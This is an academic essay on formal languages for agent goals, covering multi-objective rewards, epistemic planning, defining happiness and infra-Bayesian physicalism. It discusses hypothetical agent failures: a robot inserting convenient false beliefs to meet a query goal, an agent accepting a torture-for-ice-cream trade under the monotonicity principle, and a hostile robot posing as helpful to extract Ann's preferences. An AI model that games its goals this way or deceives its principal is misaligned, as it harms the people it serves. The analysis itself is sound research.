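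### Several rewards or one

Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward can represent several objectives by giving each a weight. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley reply in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that sometimes no choice of weights leads to the best compromise. Suppose the robot has three ways to clean the flat, which score as follows on a typical day.

| Plan | Tidiness | Quiet |
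|---|---|---|
| Vacuum all day | 10 | 0 |
| Don't clean | 0 | 10 |
| Sweep by hand | 4 | 4 |

Ann can put up with some dust and some noise, so she prefers sweeping to vacuuming or not cleaning. If tidiness has weight *w* and quiet has weight 1 − *w*, sweeping always scores 4. Vacuuming scores 10*w* and not cleaning scores 10(1 − *w*), and at least one of these is always 5 or more. A robot that maximises a weighted sum will therefore never sweep.

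Skalse and Abate prove that this limitation is general. If several rewards combine into a ranking of policies, and a single Markov reward can express that ranking, then a weighted sum of the original rewards can express it too. They compare this to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955, under which certain assumptions force a group's utility to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate show that, except in trivial cases, a Markov reward can't express any of these ways to combine objectives:

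- Put the objectives in order of priority and use later ones only to break ties.
- Judge each policy by its worst score.
- Count how many objectives reach a set threshold.
- Maximise one objective, provided another stays above a threshold.

The designer can still reduce Ann's preference to one number by scoring each day's history by the lower of its two totals, which gives sweeping 4 and the other plans 0. Vamplew and colleagues accept that such non-linear scores are possible but point out their drawbacks. The score may be known only at the end of the day, because a robot that has been quiet all morning could still be noisy in the afternoon. The robot then learns slowly because it gets no feedback until evening. It also has to track its running totals for tidiness and noise. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that needs these totals anyway might as well learn from the separate rewards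 directly.

Keeping the rewards separate also lets the designer choose when to combine them. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning to decide between vacuuming all day and not cleaning. Its scores average 5 for tidiness and 5 for quiet. If the designer averages each score over many days and then takes the worse average, the coin gets 5 and beats sweeping, which gets 4. But one of the coin's two scores is 0 on any given day, so if the designer takes the worse score within each day, the coin gets 0 and sweeping still gets 4. Ann would probably want the scores combined within each day for her flat. Goal 7 needs the averages taken first because it concerns an average over possible runs, and an agent that receives only one combined number per run can't use that method.

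Keeping the rewards separate also helps when people change their minds. If Ann has a baby and quiet becomes more important, a robot trained on one combined reward has to learn a new policy. A robot that has learned the separate totals for many policies could switch to a quieter one at once. It could also explain that it took the slower route because the faster one was twice as noisy.

These arguments seem right about trade-offs, but they have limits. Silver and colleagues prefer one reward partly because solutions to special problems often don't generalise, while a solution to the general problem covers the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that one reward is itself a special case, with only one objective. That is true of the notation, but a method for several objectives usually takes more computation, and each added objective increases the amount. The designer must also choose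 a function that combines the scores. Separate rewards allow a more flexible function, but they don't make it easier to specify what Ann would accept.

### Absolute priorities

Some people would object to any trade-off between Ann's safety and a tidy floor. They might want a lexicographic goal, under which the robot compares policies by safety and considers tidiness only if two policies are exactly equally safe.

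Subramani and colleagues show that some goals of this kind can't be expressed even by giving every policy its own number. Suppose safety can take any value from 0 to 1. At each level of safety, tidier policies need higher numbers, so the policies at that level span a stretch of the number line. These stretches can't overlap, because every safer policy has to score higher than every less safe one. Each stretch contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such numbering is possible.

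This impossibility matters less in practice, because computers store numbers to a limited precision. If the designer rounds safety to the nearest 0.001 and tidiness runs from 0 to 1, then 1,001 times the rounded safety score plus the tidiness score gives the intended order. A more serious difficulty is that nearly everything the robot does slightly affects safety. If sweeping adds a one in a trillion chance that Ann trips over the broom, a robot with this goal won't sweep. Most people who say that safety comes first probably want the robot to keep the risk below some low limit and otherwise get on with the cleaning.

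### Risk and possibility

Caution is also hard to represent with Markov rewards. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain 5 points to a 50% chance of 11 points, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists usually represent such a preference with a function that flattens out as the total rises. With square roots, for example, the certain option has a value of 2.24 and the gamble has an average value of 1.66.

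Skalse and Abate prove that this caution can't be built into the rewards themselves if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is. If two Markov rewards put all conceivable histories in the same order, their totals can then differ only in their zero point and unit, so a designer can't flatten the scale without changing the order. A suitable reward may exist for a particular environment, where many conceivable histories can't occur, but the designer would need to know the environment in detail to find it. A utility function over whole histories can express the caution without that knowledge.

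Goals about what the agent *could* do are harder to represent. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". For example, the household robot might have to remain able to return to its charger. It wouldn't have to go back, but it must avoid places where it would get stuck, such as a room whose door locks behind it.

If the designer knows the house, a reward can penalise the robot for entering any such room. Skalse and Abate prove that for every modal task, a suitable ordinary reward exists in each particular environment. But no single reward works in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what could happen. For example, a list of rooms to avoid in one house would be useless in another. Linear temporal logic doesn't help either, because its formulas concern only what does happen. Computation tree logic can express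 many statements about what could happen.

Utility functions over observations can't always distinguish a locked door from an unlocked one, for the same reason that they can't distinguish a happy Ann from one who is pretending to be happy. If the robot sits in a room all day without trying the door, its observation history may be identical in both cases. A utility function over the robot's world model could distinguish them if the model included the lock.

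Goals like this can provide a margin of safety. Skalse and Abate suggest that a robot trained in a simulation should avoid both danger and situations from which it could quickly get into danger, because the simulation may underestimate some risks.

### Incomparable values

For any two policies, all 17 encodings compared by Subramani and colleagues either rank one above the other or treat them as equal. People, however, may have no preference between two options without considering them equal. Abel and Ho mention two critics of the completeness axiom, which rules this out. The game theorist Robert Aumann developed utility theory without it in a 1962 paper, and Ruth Chang argues against the idea that any two experiences can be compared.

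A small improvement can show whether two options are equally good or can't be ranked. Suppose Ann can spend Saturday visiting her grandmother or hiking, and considers neither better. She would prefer the visit with a slice of cake to the visit without it. If the plain visit and the hike were exactly equal, adding cake would make the visit better than the hike, but Ann may still be unable to say which she prefers. Giving each option a single number can't describe this. If a higher number always means better, the hike needs the same number as both visits, but the visit with cake needs a higher number than the plain visit.

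A set of utility functions can describe it. One option is better than another only if every function in the set agrees.

| Option | Utility if family matters most | Utility if fresh air matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | 10 | 5 |
| Visit with cake | 11 | 6 |
| Hike | 5 | 10 |

The visit with cake beats the plain visit in both columns, and neither visit is comparable with the hike. This encoding can express goals that even a complete ranking of policies can't, because a complete ranking must compare every pair of policies.

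The robot still has to do something on Saturday. It could pick any option that no other option beats. But if it swaps the visit with cake for the hike, then swaps the hike for the plain visit, it ends up with a worse option than it started with, even though neither swap was to a worse option. To avoid this, it needs a further rule, such as never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. Incomplete preferences can therefore be encoded, but they determine the agent's behavior less fully than a utility function would.

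### Whether the missing goals are reasonable

Defenders of utility functions can reply that an encoding loses nothing by leaving out irrational goals. Subramani and colleagues take this reply seriously. When only finitely many histories are possible, a complete ranking of lotteries over them must violate continuity or independence if no utility function can express it. They ask whether there is much to gain from a more expressive encoding if rationality requires both axioms.

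The reply works well against absolute priorities. A lexicographic goal that puts avoiding harm before tidiness violates continuity, because it rules out any chance of harm, however small, for the sake of a tidy floor. A robot with this goal would not sweep, and few owners would accept that.

Goal 7 violates independence, as the example of deliveries on icy days showed. Its defenders have to explain why a parcel that is certain to arrive is no better than one with a 5% chance of being lost. The die raises the same problem as the ice, because a robot that rolled a 20 and then applied goal 7 from scratch would deliver the parcel. It can keep to its plan only by taking into account rolls that didn't happen.

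Because of the threshold, the function *f* from earlier also scores a 94% chance of arrival at 0, the same as throwing the parcel away. The designer can fix this by scoring every probability up to 95% at its face value and every higher one at 0.95. But this version still contradicts expected utility, because it treats 95% and 100% as equal.

Someone who says that 95% is enough may mean only that further improvement isn't worth the effort. A utility function can express that by subtracting a penalty for battery use or time. Maximising the probability of arrival also satisfies goal 7 whenever that is possible, so for a single parcel with no competing goals, failing to express the goal exactly does no harm.

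The case is less clear for the courier company that promises 95%. Its goal might be for at least 95% of this year's parcels to arrive. A utility function can express that goal because it concerns one long history, but it differs from goal 7. If each of 1,000 parcels has an independent 95% chance of arriving, the company has only about a 54% chance of delivering at least 950. Raising each parcel's chance to 96% increases this to about 95%, so a higher probability is better under this goal. If the contract instead specifies the probability itself, as a safety standard for a machine might, the company has a reason to care about exactly what goal 7 describes.

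The reply therefore works for many owners who would state goal 7, because they would accept a utility function once they saw the alternatives. But it doesn't show that utility functions can express every goal. Someone who really is indifferent above 95% still has a goal, though a strange one. If we refuse to call it a goal because it violates the axioms, we make the claim that utility functions express all goals true by definition.

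### Why the most general encodings help least

The encoding at the top of the comparison is a list of the policies from best to worst, so it can express every ranking. For a robot with 100 states and 4 actions, the designer would have to rank 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰, even without counting those that make random choices. If someone could write out the list, it would still leave the robot little to work out and be no use in a different house, just as a goal written as a single policy would.

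Slightly less general encodings have similar problems. Subramani and colleagues consider one that can apply any function to the expected totals of several rewards. It reaches its full expressive power only with a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. For the same robot, that is 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 rewards.

Another encoding applies any function to the total reward of each history. It is exactly as expressive as utility functions over histories, because the designer can choose rewards that give every history a different total, then choose a function that maps each total to the desired utility. If there are 40 possibilities at each step, giving every 100-step history its own total takes about 160 digits, while ordinary computer numbers have about 16. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that results like this depend on technicalities that a real learning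 program may be unable to exploit.

The comparison also assumes policies that depend only on the current state. If the robot has a memory, some encodings near the top lose their advantage. The robot might toss a coin once to pick a tune and play it forever, or toss a coin before every tune. Both policies play each tune with probability 50% at each step, so no encoding based only on how often the agent takes each action can distinguish them. A reward machine can distinguish them by rewarding the robot for repeating the last tune.

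Nobody has yet proved the suspected trade-off between expressive power and tractability. Abel and Ho treat it as a matter of design. Their table of goal languages lists what each can express and what it makes easier, such as generalising to new situations. The table includes satisficing (accepting anything good enough, as in goal 7) but lists its practical advantages as unknown.

| Expressive power, according to Abel and Ho | Goal languages |
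|---|---|
| Same as Markov reward | Markov reward; distributional (predicts the whole range of totals, not just the average); first-order logic |
| Greater than Markov reward | Average reward; risk-sensitive; constrained; lexicographic; satisficing; Blackwell optimal (best for every discount factor close enough to 1); temporal logic; reward programs |

In at least one case, neither formalism is more expressive than the other under the definition that Subramani and colleagues use. Average reward can express some goals that Markov reward can't, but it can't express the goal about roses on the first day, which Markov reward can.

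Two languages with the same expressive power can still differ in how useful they are. Similarly, Brock (2024) writes in *Intelligence as Computation* that digital, analogue and quantum computation are equally powerful in principle, but that some problems are much easier to solve with one than with another.

Researchers have often built a separate method for each kind of goal. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for lexicographic, constrained, risk-sensitive and some modal goals. They also suggest a more general method for goals that combine several expected totals in a smooth formula. The agent would work out which small change to its policy raises the combined score, make that change, and repeat. This wouldn't work directly for the sharp threshold in goal 7. Below 95%, a small improvement leaves the score at 0, so the agent can't tell which change to make.

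A designer could still combine all these encodings into one by giving each goal a label specifying which rules the agent should use. The result would be a single, very expressive language, so the argument for several encodings doesn't show that a universal one is impossible. But the agent would need a different planning method for each label, and the labels wouldn't specify how to combine goals from different languages. For example, "Deliver the parcel with probability at least 95%, and never wake Ann" combines a probability threshold with a temporal formula. If no policy satisfies both, the designer has to decide which matters more, because neither language has a rule for this.

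## Whether goals about minds can be encoded like goals about matter

Never waking Ann is a goal about a mind, so a language must be able to refer to minds as well as objects to express it. Goal 3 is the easiest of the test goals about minds because it concerns the robot's own knowledge. Goal 4 concerns Ann's knowledge, which the robot has to infer. Goal 5 concerns how Ann feels, and people disagree about what a feeling is.

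### The robot's own knowledge

A false belief is enough to satisfy the query formula for goal 3, ◇(B wasLocked ∨ B ¬wasLocked), because the formula only requires the robot to have an answer. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues observe that a query goal often reduces to a simple test on the agent's own state, which is why some programming languages don't treat it as a goal.

In de Boer and colleagues' language, an agent's beliefs must be consistent but need not be true, and an agent can't keep a goal that it believes it has achieved. False beliefs therefore affect physical goals too, since a robot that wrongly believes the box is in room B will stop moving it. That robot has failed at goal 1 without noticing, whereas with the query formula its false belief counts as success.

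The language also has a basic action that inserts a statement into the agent's beliefs. A robot that could use this action freely could adopt "the door was locked" without going near the door, much as an agent with a delusion box can choose what it sees. To prevent this, the formula has to tie the belief to the fact:

◇[(wasLocked ∧ B wasLocked) ∨ (¬wasLocked ∧ B ¬wasLocked)]

To plan with this formula, the robot needs a model of both the door and its own future beliefs about the door. It can then work out that some ways of forming a belief are more likely than others to produce a true one.

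A designer could instead reward the robot for gaining information. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the robot gives probability *p* to the door having been locked, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and 0 when the robot is certain, and the reward is the decrease in this value. Suppose *p* starts at 50%, and trying the handle gives the right answer 95% of the time.

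| Plan | Chance of having an answer | Chance that the answer is right | Information reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "it was locked" without looking | 100% | 50% | 1 bit |
| Try the handle | 100% | 95% | 0.71 bits |

The query formula rates the plans equally, the information reward favours inserting the belief, and only the repaired formula favours trying the handle. The information reward works better for a robot whose beliefs change only in response to evidence. Such a robot can't insert the belief, and it gets credit for partial progress, which the formula doesn't give. But the reward can still penalise the robot for correcting a mistake. If the robot is 99% sure that the door was locked, and good evidence to the contrary lowers its confidence to 50%, the entropy of its belief rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit.

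A reward equal to the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the robot assigns to the true answer avoids both problems. A robot that raises this probability from 1% to 50% improves its score from −6.6 to −1, while one that makes itself certain without looking risks an infinite penalty. However, either someone who knows the answer must award the score, or the robot must estimate it from its current model before acting. The reward must also be specific to the door, because a robot rewarded for information about anything might do better by reading an encyclopaedia.

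A lucky guess still satisfies the repaired formula. To exclude guesses, one could require that the robot would have reached the right answer whether or not the door was locked, but linear temporal logic can't express conditions on what could have happened. This limitation rarely matters in practice, because a robot that maximises its chance of being right will try the handle anyway.

### Ann's knowledge

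For goal 4, the robot has to change what Ann knows. Epistemic planning is the search for actions that lead from one state of knowledge to another. *DEL-based epistemic planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) surveys the version based on dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how knowledge changes.

The logic represents Ann's knowledge by the situations she can't rule out. She knows that the door is locked, written K_Ann locked, if the real situation is among these and the door is locked in all of them. Suppose the door starts unlocked and Ann doesn't know whether it is locked.

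| What the robot does | The door | What Ann considers possible | Does she know it is locked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Unlocked | Locked or unlocked | No |
| Locks the door unseen | Locked | Locked or unlocked | No |
| Locks the door, then tells her | Locked | Locked | Yes |
| Tells her it is locked without locking it | Unlocked | Locked | No, her belief is false |

The robot can find the plan in the third row the same way it plans to move a box. Each action has conditions and effects, and some of the effects are changes to Ann's list of possibilities. The main addition is that one action can look different to different people. *Small undecidable problems in epistemic planning* handles this by representing an action as a graph of events, with links between events that an agent can't tell apart. For example, if the robot whispers to Ben in the next room, Ann can't tell the whisper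 from nothing happening.

Achieving a goal about who knows what can require private messages. Suppose Ann and Ben should both know that the door is locked, but neither should learn that the other knows. Telling them together would fail, but telling each of them privately would work. *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* gives an example with the same three actions (tell one agent, tell the other, tell both), in which the two private messages reach the goal in either order.

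A goal can also be to keep someone ignorant, as with a surprise party. According to Son (2017), planners for a single agent could already find a plan after which the agent knows something, but no available system could check whether the agent would remain ignorant after every plan up to a given length. Such a check would be useful in computer security.

The possible-situations model also implies that Ann knows everything that follows logically from what she knows. If she knows that the door locks itself at ten and that it is past ten, then the door is locked in every situation she considers possible, so in the model she knows that it is locked. The real Ann may not have put the two facts together. The robot would then treat goal 4 as achieved and say nothing, even though she needed a reminder.

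### Planning with several minds

Three blocks on a table can form only 13 arrangements, so a program looking for a way to stack them can check them all. The same approach works for one agent's knowledge if the agent always knows what it knows and what it doesn't. With three yes-or-no facts, there are 8 possible situations and 255 sets of situations that the agent might consider possible. Five facts give over 4 billion sets, but the search still ends, so the problem is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a plan exists.

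If there are two agents, Ann and Ben, Ann may wonder what Ben knows, what Ben thinks she knows, and so on without limit. There are therefore infinitely many possible states of knowledge about even a single door. Bolander and Andersen proved in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems* (2011) that planning for several agents is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine in every case whether a plan exists.

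Bolander and Andersen's proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing had shown that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. Bolander and Andersen construct planning problems that imitate the run of a given program, so that a plan exists exactly when the program stops. A program that could always determine whether a plan exists would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

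The problem is undecidable with only two agents, even if every action changes only beliefs. It is undecidable with a single agent if that agent can fail to notice its own ignorance. Researchers have therefore looked for restrictions that make the problem decidable. The table gives part of Bolander's summary.

| Permitted actions | Everyone sees what happens | Some people may not see what happens |
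|---|---|---|
| Only inform people, under conditions about physical facts | NP-complete | Decidable, using at most exponential memory |
| Can also change physical facts, under conditions about physical facts | PSPACE-hard | Decidable, but with no practical limit on the time |
| Can change physical facts, under conditions that may mention knowledge | PSPACE-hard | Undecidable |

"NP-complete" means roughly that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. "PSPACE-hard" problems are at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. A designer who wants a decidable problem can ban actions such as "if Ben doesn't know, tell Ann", or can ignore beliefs nested beyond a certain depth, at the risk of missing plans that depend on them.

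Goals about matter can be undecidable too. If someone wires a lamp to a computer with unlimited memory so that the lamp lights when a program stops, no general method can determine whether it will ever light. The difficulty comes from the unlimited number of situations, which physical problems can also have. The theorem doesn't make every goal about knowledge hard, since the robot can achieve goal 4 in two steps.

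### Defining happiness

Goal 5 raises a different problem, because "Ann is happy" has no obvious formula comparable to K_Ann locked. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes Bostrom's point that "Computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives." A programmer must ultimately define the word using things the computer already has, such as mathematical operations and the contents of memory locations. Bostrom concludes that writing out a complete human goal this way is hopelessly out of reach. Petersen adds that philosophers can't even agree on how to define happiness in other abstract terms.

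But "paperclip" isn't a primitive either. Petersen asks whether staples would count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that would snap in use. It is also unclear whether an ordinary clip would still count if nobody were left to use it. Showing the machine a sample and telling it to make more like it doesn't help much, because the machine would still need a specification of which similarities matter. The sample's shape might matter, but its history and the dust on its surface probably don't.

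Bostrom's argument is a good reason not to write complex goals by hand, whether they are about matter or minds. The owner of a paperclip factory can decide that staples don't count as paperclips, and nobody can show that this is false. But a designer who decides that a certain state isn't painful may be wrong, and someone may suffer as a result.

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind have a reply. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role among causes and effects. Pain, for instance, is the state that injuries tend to cause and that leads people to wince, complain and avoid whatever hurt them. If happiness has a similar role, goal 5 becomes

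∃x [HappyRole(x) ∧ in(Ann, x)]

In words, Ann is in some state *x* that plays the role of happiness. The designer would define HappyRole by listing causes and effects, which Ho also used to describe a jet engine. The robot could then look for a hidden variable in its model of Ann that fits the description. A smile would be only one effect among many, so paralysing her face into a smile wouldn't work. The role can also include a tendency to hide feelings from certain people, which helps if Ann pretends to be happy.

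Writing the role in enough detail is difficult, and critics argue that even with enough detail, a system could have all the right causes and effects without feeling anything. If so, the formula would define the causes and effects of happiness but leave out the experience, which is what most people care about. Defining experience by example, such as a toothache and the taste of coffee, has the same problem as Petersen's paperclip, because a machine would still need to know what the examples have in common.

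There is no agreed definition of consciousness for a programmer to encode. *The Weirdness of the World* has a chapter on defining consciousness and another on whether there is something it is like to be a garden snail. Two people can agree on everything a snail's nervous system does and still disagree about whether the snail feels anything. If they agreed on all the physical facts about a staple, they could only disagree about whether the word "paperclip" applies to it.

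The objection matters less for Ann than for snails or software, because almost everyone agrees that she has experiences. A role that fits what people know about human happiness would probably be good enough for the household robot, even if it described only something that always accompanies the feeling in people.

### Minds and matter as computations

Another approach is to find a single kind of thing that both minds and matter consist of and define every goal in terms of it. Vanessa Kosoy, introduced in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has developed a theory that uses computations. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), the theory starts from the view that something exists if a particular computation is running anywhere in the universe, in any way.

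On this view, Ann's enjoyment of dinner is a computation that her brain carries out. A diamond can also be defined in terms of computation, because a designer can specify diamonds using a theory of physics and then ask whether the universe is running the calculations that describe one. A utility function over computations can therefore cover both enjoyment and diamonds. Kosoy uses losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to minimize them.

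The theory uses a set Γ of "computational universes", each of which assigns an answer to every computation under consideration. The physical history of the world is compatible with some subset α of Γ. A computation is running if every member of α assigns it the same answer. For example, if every member of α assigns 63 to 7 × 9, then something physical depends on the answer, perhaps a calculator or 63 tiles in a 7-by-9 grid. If some members assign 63 and others 42, nothing physical depends on the answer.

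For example, if two programs can each output 0 or 1, there are four computational universes, 00, 01, 10 and 11. If α = {10, 11}, its members agree about the first program and disagree about the second, so only the first is running. The agent's loss function takes a pair (γ, α), where γ is the computational universe with the correct answers and must belong to α.

The bridge transform is a rule for determining which computations might be running, given the agent's beliefs about physics and computation. The result depends on how strongly the physical world reflects a program's output. Suppose a lamp is lit with probability 90% if a program outputs 1 and 30% if it outputs 0. These probabilities differ by 60 percentage points, so under the theory, the probability that the program isn't running can be at most 40%.

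This approach removes some of the earlier difficulties with world models. The loss doesn't depend on what the agent observes, so a robot can care about Ann while she is out of sight. Every agent's loss function also takes the same kind of input, so the robot and Ann can have exactly the same goal even though they have different senses. It makes no difference where a computation runs, so if the robot planned its day by simulating a miserable Ann in complete detail, it would create a miserable Ann. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out that such an agent can avoid this by using rough estimates, since it can know that an experience would be unpleasant without simulating it in full.

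### Whether suffering can count against an outcome

The original theory has the strange consequence that running more computations can never make an outcome worse, which is called the monotonicity principle. Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. For this agent, no outcome can be worse than seeing neither room or better than seeing both. The principle also implies that no outcome can be worse than the destruction of everything, and that adding a separate world can never be bad, whatever happens in it.

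The reason is that an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions, rather than the single one an ordinary expected-utility maximiser has, and chooses the action with the best worst case across that set. For example, if one delivery route succeeds 80% of the time and another between 60% and 95%, it takes the first. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* compares this to assuming that a malevolent deity controls whatever the known laws do not determine.

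The original bridge transform can establish that a computation is running, but never that it isn't, because some unseen detail of the world might be running it. An agent that dislikes a computation therefore assumes that it is already running somewhere. If *S* is the set of computations that the agent knows are running, it acts on the highest loss among all the sets *T* that contain *S*:

L\*(S) = max L(T), over all T ⊇ S

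The essay on monotonicity gives an example in which an agent can create a person and torture him for a hundred years in exchange for a child getting an ice cream. Suppose the designer assigns a loss of 100 to the torture and a loss of −1 to the ice cream.

| Computations known to be running | Loss the designer intended | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 100 |
| Ice cream only | −1 | 99 |
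| Torture only | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 99 | 99 |

If the agent refuses the offer, neither computation is known to be running. The agent still counts a loss of 100, because it assumes that the torture is happening somewhere anyway. It also assumes that the ice cream happens only if the agent makes it happen, so accepting reduces the loss to 99, and the agent accepts.

This reasoning requires that another copy of the same suffering add little or no badness. Kosoy's theory counts exact duplicates only once, but the essay shows that it is enough for the badness of *n* identical copies to grow more slowly than *n*. If it grows with the square root of *n*, and the agent assumes that a trillion copies already exist, one more adds only about 0.0000005 times as much badness as the first. Someone who thinks a thousand identical tortures are a thousand times as bad as one can reject the assumption of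 slower growth, but would also have to reject part of Kosoy's theory.

Goal 5 can still be encoded under the principle. A designer can assign a low loss to the computation of a happy Ann, and the robot will then prefer making her happy to leaving her miserable. But the designer can't encode the goal that a miserable life not begin. A robot choosing between creating someone who will suffer and creating nobody could never prefer to create nobody for that person's sake.

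Kosoy regards this as a serious problem and has considered several responses. One is that people who think some lives are worse than nothing may not reason as perfect physicalists. Another is that the principle may be correct and we should accept it. She has also suggested that the principle would do limited harm in practice, because computing power spent on suffering is unavailable for happiness. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* strongly rejects this last defence. The defence seems weak, since it prevents suffering only if there is always something better to run instead.

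A commenter on the essay suggests a different kind of pessimism. Random changes usually make a house or a human body worse, so it makes sense for an agent to expect bad results from what it is uncertain about. But random changes would improve a minefield, because some of the mines would go off with nobody there. The commenter proposes setting utility to zero at the state that random disturbance leads to, and having the agent assume that whatever it can't control pushes outcomes towards zero. The agent would then expect bad states to be fragile as well as good ones. Nobody in the discussion has shown whether the theory's proofs would still hold after this change.

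The 2025 revision removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. Roughly, the new version assumes that no more computations are running than the agent's beliefs about physics require. The agent then compares the intended losses, 0 for refusing and 99 for accepting, and refuses to create the tortured person. The revision proves that the new version always produces a consistent set of beliefs about which computations are running.

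Kosoy had earlier considered a similar change and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. Suppose the robot has a rough description of the house, and a more detailed one reveals a chip under the floor simulating Ann. Under the original rule, the rough description left this possibility open, so the new detail only narrows the robot's beliefs. Under the revised rule, the robot had assumed there was no such simulation, so it has to reverse a belief. In a reply under the essay, a defender of the theory says that this advantage of the original rule is only conjectured to matter for learning.

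### What would settle the dispute

A language with operators for belief and time can state goals 3 and 4, which are about knowledge. The remaining task is to find classes of problems that planners can solve quickly. For goals about suffering, the useful result would be a theorem about how well agents learn. If an agent with the revised bridge transform can be shown to learn nearly as well as one with the original, there is little reason to keep the monotonicity principle. If every rule without the principle prevents learning, a goal of preventing suffering will need some other formalism.

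Neither result would identify which computations are happy. Kosoy's theory lets a designer write "the computation of a happy Ann is running", but the designer still has to specify which computation that is. This is Bostrom's problem again, although functionalists can reasonably say it is now in a better form, because a causal role is easier to describe in terms of computations than in terms of atoms.

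Someone who thinks experience depends on what a brain is made of has to reject the theory's starting point. On that view, a silicon copy of Ann's brain could run the same computation and feel nothing. Any loss function on computations would have to assign the same loss to her brain and the copy.

An experiment can't easily decide between these views. If surgeons replaced part of Ann's brain with a chip that performed the same computation, both sides would predict that she gives the same answers as before, including that she feels fine, because her answers are outputs of that computation. Settling whether she was right would require a theory of experience that both sides accepted on other grounds. The household robot doesn't need such a theory to look after Ann as she is now, but it would need one to decide whether to replace her with a program.

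## Whether beneficial and malicious goals have the same form

A robot that understands Ann well enough to make her happy could use the same knowledge to make her miserable. If a utility function *u* is higher when Ann is better off, −*u* ranks every history in the opposite order. Negating a reward function has the same effect. In temporal logic, a policy that satisfies φ with probability *p* satisfies ¬φ with probability 1 − *p*. According to the symmetry claim, any encoding that can state "Ann does well" can therefore state "Ann does badly" by negation.

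Beneficial and malicious goals have the same form in most encodings, but the language has to allow a goal's sign to be reversed. For example, the monotonicity principle in Kosoy's original theory lets a designer write the malicious goal of starting a miserable life but not the goal of preventing one.

The effect of the minus sign also depends on how *u* scores different outcomes. Suppose *u* is 1 if Ann is happy and 0 if she isn't. A robot that maximises −*u* could keep her unconscious. If *u* instead runs from −10 for misery, through 0 for unconsciousness, to 10 for bliss, the robot would try to keep her awake and miserable. A designer who can only distinguish "happy" from "not happy" can't specify the second goal.

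### Making Ann fail

Test goal 6 is for Ann to fail at whatever she is trying to do. Let *g* be a goal that she might have, and let S(h, g) be 1 if she succeeds at *g* in history *h*, −1 if she tries and fails, and 0 otherwise. A helpful robot that isn't sure what Ann wants could maximise the expected value of

Σ_g P(g | h) · S(h, g)

This is Dewey's formula for a value learner, with the candidate utility functions taken from Ann's possible goals. A hostile robot would maximise the same sum with a minus sign in front. Both robots need a list of goals that Ann might have, a rule for inferring her goal from what she does, and a way to recognise success.

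Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls an agent with this kind of goal an "anti-agent" and observes that vengeful people already come close to this. He adds that the target need not exist. An anti-agent could ruin a dead man's country because the man would have wanted it left alone. Goal 6 therefore takes as its input a description of someone's goal, which can outlast the person.

Ann would respond differently to the two robots. In an assistance game, she and the robot share a reward, so she has a reason to show it what she wants. If the robot's reward is the negative of hers, she has a reason to mislead it. Suppose the woman who makes two items while a robot watches values a paperclip at 0.9 and a staple at 0.1. The robot assumes that she made what she prefers, and then makes 90 items of one kind.

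| What she makes | Worth to her | Worth of a helpful robot's 90 items | Worth of a hostile robot's 90 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.8 | 81 | 9 |
| Two staples | 0.2 | 9 | 81 |

With the helpful robot, Ann should make paperclips. With the hostile one, she should give up 1.6 in value by making staples, because the robot will infer that she prefers staples and make 90 paperclips. A cleverer hostile robot would expect this and stop trusting her choices, but then it would learn nothing from them. The hostile goal is no harder to write than the helpful one, but it is harder to pursue once Ann knows about it. Until she knows, she will teach the robot freely, so a hostile robot has good reason to seem helpful.

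### Kindness and spite in one formula

Economists who study how people treat one another often use one number to represent both kindness and spite. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives each person a weight between −1 and 1 on other people's money. A person with a positive weight is altruistic, one with a weight of 0 is selfish, and one with a negative weight is spiteful.

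He applies this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. A selfish player would accept even a few cents, yet players often reject splits that leave them $3 or more. Spite can explain such rejections. If the offer is $2, a player with a weight of −0.5 values accepting it at 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −2 and rejecting it at 0.

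Fixed weights turned out not to fit the experiments. The rejections revealed how much spite there must be among the players, and proposers drawn from the same group should then have demanded substantially more than they did. Levine therefore lets a person's weight depend on the other player's character. If *i* has the coefficient aᵢ and believes that *j* has the coefficient aⱼ, then *i* gives *j*'s money the weight

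(aᵢ + λaⱼ)/(1 + λ)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a mildly kind person with a coefficient of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.33 to someone whose coefficient is 0.6, and −0.07 to someone whose coefficient is −0.6. The same person can thus be kind to one player and slightly spiteful to another, depending on what they believe about each player's attitude.

Levine's players care about money. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, argues that someone who is glad that a friend is happy cares about the friend's utility, which may in turn depend on their own. Suppose Ann and Ben would have utilities of x_A and x_B if neither thought about the other. Ann gives Ben's utility the weight *a*, and he gives hers the weight *b*:

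U_A = x_A + a·U_B

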